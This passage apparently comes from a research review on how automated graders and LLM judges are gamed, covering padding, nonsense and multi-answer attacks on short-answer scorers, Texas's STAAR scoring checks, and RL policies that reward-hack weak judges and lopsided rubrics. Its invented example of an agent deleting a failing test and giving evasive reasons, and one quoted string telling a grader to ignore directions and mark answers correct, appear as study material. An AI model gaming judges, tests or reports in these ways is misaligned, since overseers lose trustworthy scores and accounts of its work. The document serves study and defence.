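E-rater's measures could be far from the qualities they stood for. An earlier version measured the sophistication of an essay's vocabulary by the rarity and length of its words, and its organisation and development by the number and average length of its sections. Cahill and colleagues explain that good writers tend to write more in a timed test, and that scoring models often pick up this pattern. In an anecdote about length in FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, a mother pasted the opening of a Stephen King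 story into a writing program and got a 3. Pasting the same paragraphs twice got a 4. Perelman reports that the Gettysburg Address, at 271 words, earned only 2s and 3s from several early graders.

Students used formulaic filler before automated grading existed. Perelman cites a case at Brooklyn College, from about 1983 or earlier, in which readers found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers saw immediately that someone had coached the students, but a grader that counts connecting words would have given the essays credit for them.

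Some shortcuts gain little on their own. In a 2014 ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, so the experiment shows little about the effect of replacing words throughout an essay.

### Padding with adjectives and adverbs

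Padding is the subtlest of these strategies, because the result still looks like an ordinary wrong answer. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) took wrong answers that a grader had correctly rejected, inserted a common adjective before a noun or a common adverb before a verb, and checked whether the verdict changed. The graders were BERT and T5, two language models the researchers had trained on marked answers. Padding lowered the graders' accuracy on school science questions by 10 to 21 percentage points.

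The marked answers explain part of this. The most effective adjective, "higher", appeared 75 times in correct answers and 14 times in incorrect ones, so it had presumably become weak evidence of correctness, whatever it described. Other effective words, such as "entire", hardly appeared in the marked answers but meant much the same as words that did, such as "complete".

These figures overstate what a student could achieve. They count an answer as a success if any of the many insertions changed the verdict, but a student in an exam would have to choose a few words in advance without knowing whether they would work. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of what a writer could achieve with many attempts and a visible score for each.

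### Simulated nonsense

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, tested two graders with 25,000 fake answers to the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Some fakes were random letters or words. Others were lists of nouns from the topic, correct answers with their words shuffled, or text that the language model GPT-2 generated from the first few words of a student's answer. All of them deserved zero. A simple grader that counted short sequences of letters and words rejected about 77% of the fakes, while a neural network rejected 53%. The graders gave at least some credit to up to 60% of the shuffled answers.

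The string in the title got full marks from the simple grader on a chemistry question. It contains the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". The first two occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation", which were common in good answers, and "kg" matters in chemistry on its own. The simple grader accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers to that question, and the neural grader did equally badly on a physics question. An average over ten questions can therefore hide one on which the grader accepts nearly anything.

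Letter sequences help a grader recognise that "bambboo" means "bamboo", because the two words share fragments such as "bam". Graders that use them cope very well with misspelled answers, which makes them fairer to poor spellers, but the same tolerance also lets the nonsense through.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that students have no reason to type random letters. A student would also have to know a correct answer to shuffle it. Fake answers that used words from the question's materials are more realistic, and both graders accepted them more often than fakes that used general English.

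### High accuracy on honest answers

The clearest evidence comes from *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which studied a grader called ACTA on 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam for medical students in the US and Canada. Each question described a patient and asked for a short answer, such as a diagnosis. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked and copies the mark of the most similar one, if it is similar enough. On real answers, ACTA had an F1 score of 0.98.

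The researchers then simulated students who didn't know the answer. Some fake answers consisted of words from the patient description, and ACTA gave credit to 6% of them. Others were case summaries written by ChatGPT, and ACTA gave credit to 19% of those. The last group combined the right answer with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count these as incorrect, but ACTA accepted 44% of them. In earlier work on the same problem, summarised by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, giving several answers succeeded 57% of the time.

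Mixed answers may do so well because ACTA copies marks between similar answers. An answer that names the right disease and one other is still very similar to one that names only the right disease, and the comparison does not penalise the extra diagnosis, so ACTA is likely to give both the same mark.

Suppose 1,000 students answer a question, 700 of them know the answer, and the grader is right about 98% of honest answers. If everyone answers honestly, it makes about 20 mistakes. If the other 300 instead narrow the answer down to a few diseases and list them all, the grader wrongly gives about 130 of them the mark, and its accuracy falls to about 86%. If only ten students did this, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, and routine checks would probably miss it.

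The high F1 score was correct, but it didn't show how well the grader handled mixed answers because the sample contained hardly any. This real grader has the same weakness as the invented one in the QWK example.

A grader that is more accurate on honest answers isn't necessarily harder to game. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the neural grader agreed with human markers more closely than the simple one, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67, but accepted about twice as many fakes. On science questions that the graders had not seen in training, T5 was more accurate than BERT, at 76% against 66%, but padding lowered its accuracy more, by 21 points against 17. These results show that a developer can't use accuracy on honest answers to choose the more robust of two graders, though two comparisons are too few to establish that accuracy makes graders easier to game.

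A grader has to be tested on gamed answers to find out how it treats them, because its design isn't a reliable guide. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) tested how three of the best open-source graders from the ASAP-SAS competition responded to longer answers, words from the question and general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, susceptibility varied greatly between the graders, and nobody could have estimated it from their design alone.

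### Whether prompted language models resist

Most of these graders were trained on marked answers to particular questions. Most judges in reinforcement learning are instead general language models that follow a prompt, and these can at least detect that an answer is nonsense. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 a sample of the same medical answers, 100 for each strategy. They tried three prompts and reported the best, which included the question but no correct answers.

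GPT-4 accepted only 1% of the mixed answers and 3% of the case summaries. It accepted 11% of the answers made of words from the question, which was worse than ACTA. Each strategy had 100 answers, so 1% is a single answer and the true rate could be several times higher. But the gap between 1% and 11% is too large to be chance. GPT-4 graded 93% of real answers correctly.

GPT-4's explanations of its marks suggest why using words from the question earned marks. The words were often too general to indicate any disease, but GPT-4 apparently worked out the diagnosis from the question and then marked the answer correct, even though the answer contained no diagnosis. The judge that misread the coding agent's evasive reply also filled in missing content. A more knowledgeable model would be better at working out the diagnosis, so this mistake may not disappear as models improve.

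GPT-4's other errors involved partial or vague answers. It gave credit for "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis", which leaves out the cause, when the correct answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition. Among the real answers, it might accept "heart disease" when the correct answer was a specific heart condition. A policy that explains its own conduct could easily give similar answers, reporting what happened in some detail without saying why.

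GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better on all three strategies. That improvement may not extend to deliberately optimised attacks. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks could change the grades given by seven open-weight language models, with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to train the grader on examples of cheating. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues added simulated cheating, labelled as incorrect, to ACTA's training data and tested ACTA on new examples. They then repeated the experiment with one strategy left out of training each time, to see how ACTA would handle unfamiliar strategies. The table gives the share of gamed answers that received credit.

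| Strategy | Original ACTA | Trained on all three strategies | Trained on the other two only | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Case summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Mixed answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Training on all three strategies cut false credit for mixed answers from 44% to 4%, and the F1 score on real answers stayed at about 0.98. The rate still fell to 7% when mixed answers were left out of training, which suggests that a grader can learn something general about bad answers. But for words from the question, training on the other two strategies left the rate slightly higher than before.

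Combining ACTA with four other language models helped a little more. The better of two ways to combine them cut false credit for words from the question to 4.0% when the training examples left out that strategy, but false credit for mixed answers stayed at about 7%.

The researchers invented all the cheating in this study, and they caution that real students may cheat in other ways. Even the strategy they left out was their own idea, and it may have resembled the other two more than a student's new trick would.

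In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the remedies for cheating also harmed honest students. When the researchers stopped the simple grader from using letter sequences and single words, it rejected every fake of most types. But it also became much worse at recognising misspelled words, so it agreed less with human markers on real answers. A filter for answers with too many non-words also blocked 3.6% of real answers, and a filter for improbable wording blocked more than half of them. Adding shuffled answers to the training data was the best compromise, because the grader then rejected most fakes and lost the least accuracy on real answers.

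Ding and colleagues' filters are meant to pass suspicious answers to a teacher, so it matters whether people notice gaming. In their study of padding, Filighera and colleagues gave 30 wrong or partly wrong answers to experienced university graders. Four graders saw the originals and three saw padded versions. Graders found the padded answers less natural but no more suspicious. They wanted to take action in 5 of 90 judgments of padded answers and 14 of 120 judgments of originals. They disagreed about which answers looked like cheating, and those who saw the originals tended to suspect answers that were badly written or wrong. With only seven graders, the study could have missed a small effect.

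However, the same graders did not give padded answers higher marks. They could grade the answers properly without realising they had been tampered with, because an extra "immediately" added no information about why roots grow. A grader that responds only to content doesn't need a detector for this kind of cheating, which would work only if its designers had anticipated the trick.

Filighera and colleagues also suggest limiting how often students can get feedback from the grader, which would make it harder to search for weaknesses. An exam board can do that, but a developer training a policy on a judge's scores has to return a score for every attempt.

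## Practice in examinations: checks on automated scores and deferral to people

Testing bodies that use automated graders for important exams expect some scores to be wrong, so they add checks. The simplest check is to have a person mark the same answer. At ETS, human raters had already caught every real essay that the BABEL detector flagged. However, having people mark every answer uses up most of the saving from automation. Texas instead has people mark about a quarter of the answers and publishes detailed figures on the results.

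### How Texas checks its scoring engine

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated scoring engine to score written answers on its state tests (STAAR). The redesigned tests have six to seven times as many written questions as the old ones. The state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state trains the engine on answers that people have marked, and the engine uses features of both writing quality and meaning. Unlike most judges in reinforcement learning, it isn't a general-purpose language model.

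The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes an automated engine that scores every answer written in English, then sends at least 25% of them to trained markers, whose scores replace the engine's. The markers don't see the engine's score, so their marks are an independent check. In spring 2024, people marked 28.2% of the answers on the reading and writing tests. The shares below come from adding up the agency's counts for short answers and essays.

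| Why a person marked the answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random sample, to check the engine and the markers | 9.6% |
| Low confidence in the engine's score | 16.4% |
| Unusual wording or an unusual score | 2.3% |

The engine gives zero, without human review, to blank answers, answers that mostly repeat the same text, and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the question or reading passage. This blocks some of the simpler ways to game the score. Answers full of unfamiliar words go to an expert, who nearly always gives them zero too (97% to 100% of the time, depending on the question). Experts also mark essays whose scores look odd, such as a very short essay with a high score. Their marks for these essays ranged from zero to full marks, so human review was much more useful for them than for answers full of unfamiliar words.

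The agency checks for drift by comparing the engine's scores with human scores every day of the testing period. In spring 2024 it also retrained the engine on that spring's answers and rescored everything, in case students were writing differently from those in the earlier trials.

For the confidence check, a separate statistical model predicts whether the engine's score will match a human's. The answers it rates as low-confidence are harder to score. On short answers in the random sample, the engine matched the human mark 87.1% of the time, while two human markers matched each other 84.8% of the time. On low-confidence answers, these figures fell to 72.5% and 78.9%. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the human disagreements in the marks used to check the engine. Even so, human review appears to help most on low-confidence answers.

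By a rough estimate, though, about three in five disagreements were on answers that the confidence check would have passed. About 18% of the short answers outside the random sample had low confidence, and the engine's mark differed from the human mark on 27.5% of those. That accounts for only about 5 of the 12.9 percentage points of disagreement in the random sample. Some of the disagreements on answers that pass the check are due to human mistakes, but only a random sample can reveal any of them.

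### Disputed scores and appeals

The change in Texas led to a long dispute. School leaders were worried by a rise in answers scored zero. The state agency told NBC DFW that the rise came from a new rubric, which gives an off-topic answer zero however well written it is. Because the rubric and the scoring method had both changed, no one could tell from the totals alone which was responsible.

Parents and school districts can pay $50 to have a person rescore a test, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted that year received higher scores. Across the state, scores changed on about 28% of some 21,600 rescored tests. These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate, because districts choose which tests to submit, people originally marked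 some of the answers, and a rescore can't lower a mark.

Ordinary disagreement between the engine and human markers could explain much of the statewide figure. In the 2024 random sample, their scores for an essay's ideas differed 46% of the time, and the human score was higher about as often as it was lower. So if people rescored randomly chosen essays, nearly a quarter would gain marks for ideas. Such disagreement can't explain the results for third grade, where 85% of about 450 tests from Dallas gained marks, and nearly 40% of cases gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. The superintendent asked what had happened in third grade, but the newspaper reports no specific answer.

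A court rejected the districts' challenge to the scoring system in July 2025. The chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. The same limit applies to any check that uses one human mark as the correct answer.

Appeals are also a poor model for checking a judge during training. Students may appeal marks that are too low, but they have no reason to appeal marks that are too high. Appeals therefore miss wrongful credit, which is the more worrying error when the score is used as a reward.

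Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically rescored essays by students who are within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A similar rule becomes law with a new test in 2027–28, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). This directs human time to marks that could change a student's result, regardless of the engine's confidence.

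The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that the state still has people review at least a quarter of exam scores. That month, about 27,200 students gained credit after a separate yearly review by content experts. Those answers were each just a number, word or phrase, and the engine had not scored any of them. The agency gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". So even when a question has an answer key, a person may need to add acceptable answers that its writers missed.

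### Cambridge on language-model marking

Morley and Walland (2025), researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, use three fictional scenarios in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* to consider what would change if a language model did the marking. In the first, an examiner can't find out why a model has given the wrong marks to "seed" scripts, which have agreed marks and are mixed in with ordinary ones to test marking accuracy.

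A supervisor can ask a human marker to explain a mistake. Morley and Walland argue that such explanations are much more trustworthy than a model's, because examiners are trained, monitored and accountable to colleagues and regulators. They see no reason to believe that a model will give the true reason for its mark when asked. This gives developers reason to be wary of using a judge model's written critique as evidence of how it reached a verdict. People may also rationalize their marks, and Morley and Walland acknowledge that two markers can reach the same mark for different reasons. Their argument depends partly on the examination system working well.

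In another scenario, thousands of students share phrases that raise their marks. Morley and Walland recommend attacking the grader before students do, filtering out known exploits and keeping human examiners involved. They expect an examiner to notice when the same odd phrase appears in many scripts. A reviewer who sees only one of a policy's replies can't notice this kind of repetition, so reviewers of a training run should probably read replies in batches.

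### Measuring uncertainty

Texas needed many human-marked answers to train its confidence model. Three recent experiments use signs of uncertainty that come from the language model itself and are easier to obtain.

One way to check an automated score is to ask the model the same question several times and count the votes. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, on grading school science answers from the SciEntsBank data set. The model agreed with the human label 76% of the time when there were two labels, correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time when there were five, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

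The researchers then graded each answer ten times and withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. The threshold ranged from six matching runs out of ten to all ten.

| Labels | Votes required | Answers graded | Accuracy on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 of 10 | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 10 of 10 | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 6 of 10 | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 10 of 10 | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the figures imply that about 52% of the extra grades the stricter rule withheld were right, so the vote did identify answers on which the model was close to guessing. But wrong grades fell only from about 22 to 16 for every 100 answers, and all ten runs agreed on each of those 16. With five labels, the stricter rule withheld another 39% of answers, and about 53% of those grades were right, compared with 64% of the grades it kept.

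A second method uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible grade. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model and then adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling. If $z_g$ is the model's log-probability for grade *g*, the adjusted probability is

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

The researchers choose *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of marked answers, meaning that grades given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the log-probabilities of "met" and "not met" differ by 4. The model's confidence is 98% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 2. If it is right 88% of the time in such cases, *T* = 2 is the better setting. For a yes-or-no verdict, adjusting *T* this way gives a better estimate of how many verdicts are wrong but doesn't help find them, because changing *T* never changes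 which answers have the lowest confidence.

The system keeps grades with enough confidence and sends the rest to a teacher, whose corrections help retrain the model. In this experiment, the grades already in the data sets served as the teacher's corrections. On a data-mining course, the system kept 35% of the grades after one round of corrections, and their QWK was 0.88, compared with 0.54 for the rejected grades. The 0.88 is based on only about 46 answers. On SciEntsBank, where the test questions were new to the model, the QWK of accepted grades was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 in three successive rounds, never reaching the 0.80 that the researchers call expert-level.

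The third method compares the reasons a model gives. Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, had GPT-4 write six short rationales for grading each of 2,750 answers from ASAP-SAS, then grouped the rationales that meant the same thing. If a fraction $p_j$ of the rationales falls into group *j*, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 0 if all six rationales mean the same and about 1.01 if they split into groups of three, two and one. Iyer and colleagues tested whether higher entropy predicted disagreement between two human markers. They did not test whether it predicted mistakes by GPT-4. The correlation was only 0.17. Given one answer with high disagreement and one without, entropy would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English, and close to zero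 in science and English language arts.

The entropy of GPT-4's rationales can be high even when the mark is not in doubt. In one case, the human markers agreed perfectly, but GPT-4 gave different reasons for the same low mark: the answer did not mention pythons, did not draw a contrast, and did not explain a similarity or difference. In another case, the rationales were identical but the human markers disagreed.

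### Why a grader can be confident and wrong

All three methods measure only the model's own output, so they can miss a mistake the model makes consistently. If a judge always treats a hint as a stated reason, it will give ten matching votes in ten runs, a high probability and six similar rationales. Repeatability is poor evidence of accuracy for the same reason.

Deng and colleagues found a mistake of this kind when they replaced students' answers with fixed strings, including the word "solution" and instructions to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct. The model rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the cases where it accepted one, it worked out a justification from the reference answer and attributed it to the student. The strings contained no explanation, so nothing in them was ambiguous enough to make a judge uncertain.

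Deng and colleagues also changed the wording of real answers. Paraphrasing made little difference, typing errors lowered accuracy, and swapping in synonyms lowered it most. Some swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark was not always a mistake.

A grader's confidence can be accurate on one set of answers and misleading on the next. In the second SciEntsBank round, the grader's confidence was high enough to keep 43% of its grades, but their QWK was only 0.41. Raikote and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in the answers. A policy's explanations change throughout training, so a threshold set at the start may soon be out of date.

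### What deferral would cost in training

When a judge's score for an explanation is uncertain, the developer can leave the explanation out of the update, or send it to a more expensive judge or to a person.

Suppose a run uses 10,000 prompts, samples 8 explanations for each and goes through the prompts 5 times, so the judge gives 400,000 grades. If 5% of these go to people, who spend three minutes on each, the work takes 20,000 × 3 = 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks. At the Texas rate of 28.2%, the work would take about 5,600 hours. Three minutes may be too short if the marker has to check an explanation against an agent's log.

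Deferring uncertain scores to people causes more delay with GRPO, because it can't update on a group until every explanation in the group has a score. If 5% of explanations are uncertain and they are scattered at random among groups of eight, 34% of the groups (1 − 0.95⁸) contain at least one and have to wait for a person.

Mixing markers within a group is also risky. Suppose eight explanations are equally good, but the one that goes to a person gets 0.1 less because that person is stricter than the judge. Its advantage is about −2.65, while the others get about +0.38 each. Training would discourage whatever made the judge unsure, even though the explanation was no worse. Having the same person mark the whole group avoids this, but raises the total to about 6,700 hours. The total would be lower if uncertain explanations tend to come from the same prompts.

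A more expensive judge model is faster than human graders but has the same problem. If it costs 20 times as much per grade, sending it 5% of the explanations doubles the grading bill, and sending it the whole of every affected group makes the bill nearly eight times as large. It may also make the same mistakes as the first judge. The models that marked British assignments often shared each other's mistakes.

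A random sample would probably be a better first use of human time. Marking 1% of the explanations takes 200 hours and gives 800 marks for each pass through the prompts. If 5% of the explanations wrongly received credit, the estimate's standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a rise to 10% would be easy to see. Developers could also mix in seed explanations with known verdicts, as exam boards do with scripts, though these need to resemble what the policy currently writes. Unlike Texas, developers can't fix a bad judge by rescoring everything at the end, because the policy has already learned from the earlier scores.

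### What dropping uncertain explanations might teach

Dropping uncertain explanations takes almost no resources, but it could affect what the policy learns. The effects below are predictions based on how GRPO works, not experimental results.

Dropping should remove random mistakes more effectively than systematic ones. In the two-label experiment, the errors that remained after the strictest vote were those the model made every time. A policy would be trained on fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them would be repeatable ones it can learn to exploit.

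Dropping explanations that the judge is unsure about might also protect vague ones. Suppose a group has two clear explanations that deserve 1, two wrong ones that deserve 0 and four vague ones that deserve 0.3. With correct grades the average is 0.4, so training discourages the vague ones. If the judge is unsure about those four and the developer drops them, training still favors the clear explanations over the wrong ones, but it no longer directly discourages the vague ones.

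Giving uncertain explanations a low score would discourage vagueness, but it might also penalize honest doubt. An explanation such as "I deleted the test because it kept failing, and I never checked whether it was right" may be harder to grade than a confident false reason.

With a rubric, the developer could drop only the uncertain criterion, but would have to do so for the whole group to keep the scores comparable. If 5% of the judge's verdicts are uncertain, spread at random, each criterion has a 34% chance of being dropped in a group of eight. But uncertain verdicts would probably cluster on the criteria hardest to judge, such as whether the stated reason is the real one, so the policy would get the least training on those.

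## Training experiments: how policies exploit a judge

The class in Darmstadt that tried to fool a grader submitted 620 answers in a week. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote sixteen replies to each prompt each time, producing about a million scored replies.

Unlike a student gaming a grader, a policy can exploit a judge without thinking of a trick or deciding to use it. If some of its replies happen to contain something the judge overrates, GRPO makes similar replies more likely. The result can look like deliberate cheating even if the model has no information that a judge exists.

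### Training on a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each domain, changing only the judge. They compared both judges with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no influence on the training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains.

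The researchers wanted to know how much of the credit a policy gains during training is deserved. Every 25 training steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

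Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits the explanation of the deleted test with naming the file (5 points), giving the real reason (5 points) and saying what is now unchecked (3 points). The panel accepts the file name, unanimously rejects the reason, and splits on the last criterion, so the exploitation rate is 5/13, or 38%. The measure is conservative because the disputed 3 points don't count as exploitation.

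Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that a policy is learning to exploit the judge. Some new credit comes only from the judge scoring similar replies inconsistently, and these random changes make up a larger share of new credit as real improvement slows. But random changes would not raise the average reward, and the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277, while the policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed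 close to it. The theory of systematic errors predicts this pattern.

Such a large difference between the judges would have been hard to predict from an ordinary accuracy test. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and the strong judge 0.802. The three panel models scored between 0.797 and 0.809, so the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the models checking it did. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

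Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. On a hard subset of HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy rose to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. Sonnet being a harsher judge could explain the gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. The check is only partly independent, because researchers at Scale AI led both studies and used the same weak judge.

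### A check against known answers

In both studies, language models decide what counts as a mistake. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoided this by training on school maths problems with known answers hidden from the judge. The judge had to decide from the problem and the worked solution whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 test problems, before training and after 150 steps.

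| Judge | Answers that were correct | Answers that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method could improve the policy even though using the judges' scores as the reward did not.

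One of the accepted solutions answers a problem about how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The largest judge in the table accepted this solution. The explanation is clear, its only error is the sum, and it contains no odd phrase or trick.

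Within a model family, larger judges were harder to exploit, but size predicted this poorly across families. Late in the training of a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47% of wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 76% and OLMo-2 7B accepted 89%. These policies and judges are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. The experiment does show that the divergence is real and not a product of disagreement between language models.

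### What the judges wrongly credited

To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the explanations that the training judge and the panel gave for each undeserved credit in the four main runs. It described each failure in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. These descriptions fell into three types. The replies in the table are invented and concern the deleted test.

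| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit | Similar student strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: the reply meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Names the file and says why the agent deleted it | "I deleted test_billing.py." | Listing keywords |
| Implicit as explicit: the judge supplies something the reply left out | 34.6% | Says that the test was failing | "The test did not fit the code as it now stands." | Reusing the question |
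| Imprecise verification: the reply makes a related point, or is only on the right topic | 29.4% | Says that refund rounding is now unchecked | "Refund rounding is important to check." | Staying close to the right wording |

The student strategies work for much the same reasons. On some Edgenuity questions, one expected keyword was enough for full marks. GPT-4 apparently filled in diagnoses that the answers left out, and another grader accepted "The plant needs no water".

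In about half of the cases of the second type, the reply makes the main claim but leaves out the required reason, contrast or qualification. This is a problem for explanations because users are usually asking for the reason.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect basic limits of checking replies against a rubric. The mix may also come from how the rubrics are written, because a rubric with many two-part criteria will produce many partial-compound errors whichever judge applies it. Either way, the policies don't seem to have specialized in one trick.

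The judges already had instructions to give credit only if a reply met every part of a criterion, so repeating this more firmly would probably not help much. Splitting each two-part criterion into two might help, though the study did not test this. In 32.9% of undeserved credits, the reply met one part of the criterion but missed another.

### Fooling the rubric instead of the judge

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. If the rubric leaves out something important, a reply can meet every criterion and still be worse than one that meets fewer.

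Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare replies from the untrained model and the policy trained on the strong medical judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the policy gained and lost.

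| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on "presence" criteria, which reward including something such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, and 8.6% was on "absence" criteria, which reward avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because a policy can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any reply. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

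Such a lopsided rubric is hard to avoid because its author can list the facts a good answer contains, but not all the ways an answer might mislead. In Messick's terms, the rubric underrepresents the construct, and training did not preserve the qualities the rubric omitted.

The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. Its instructions asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long reply with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That makes sense for medical advice, but it probably increased the preference for the untrained model. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but also more claims in total, and the proportion that were false hardly changed.

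HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76% of their weight on presence. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 below the untrained model's, compared with 1.02 below on the original prompts. The rubrics' balance may not explain the smaller gap, because the policy wasn't trained on HealthBench's prompts or rubrics.

Writing at length and giving several answers are two student strategies that work this way. Both would work on the rubric for the deleted test, which gives 13 of its 17 points for the presence of content, about the same share as in HealthBench. Suppose the agent writes that the test was failing, slow, out of date and a duplicate of another test. The real reason is in the list, so an accurate judge awards the 5 points for stating it. The medical exam's rules counted such a list as wrong, but this rubric doesn't. Its author would have to add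 a penalty for reasons that the log doesn't support.

A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training on the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 after training on the strong one.

### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer would like to stop there. The training judge's reward can't be used to find that point, because in all four main runs it was highest at or near the end. The panel's reward would work, but it requires three expensive verdicts per criterion.

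Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten replies to each of 300 test prompts. Then they calculate how probable each reply is according to the same policy, with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question}) - \log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

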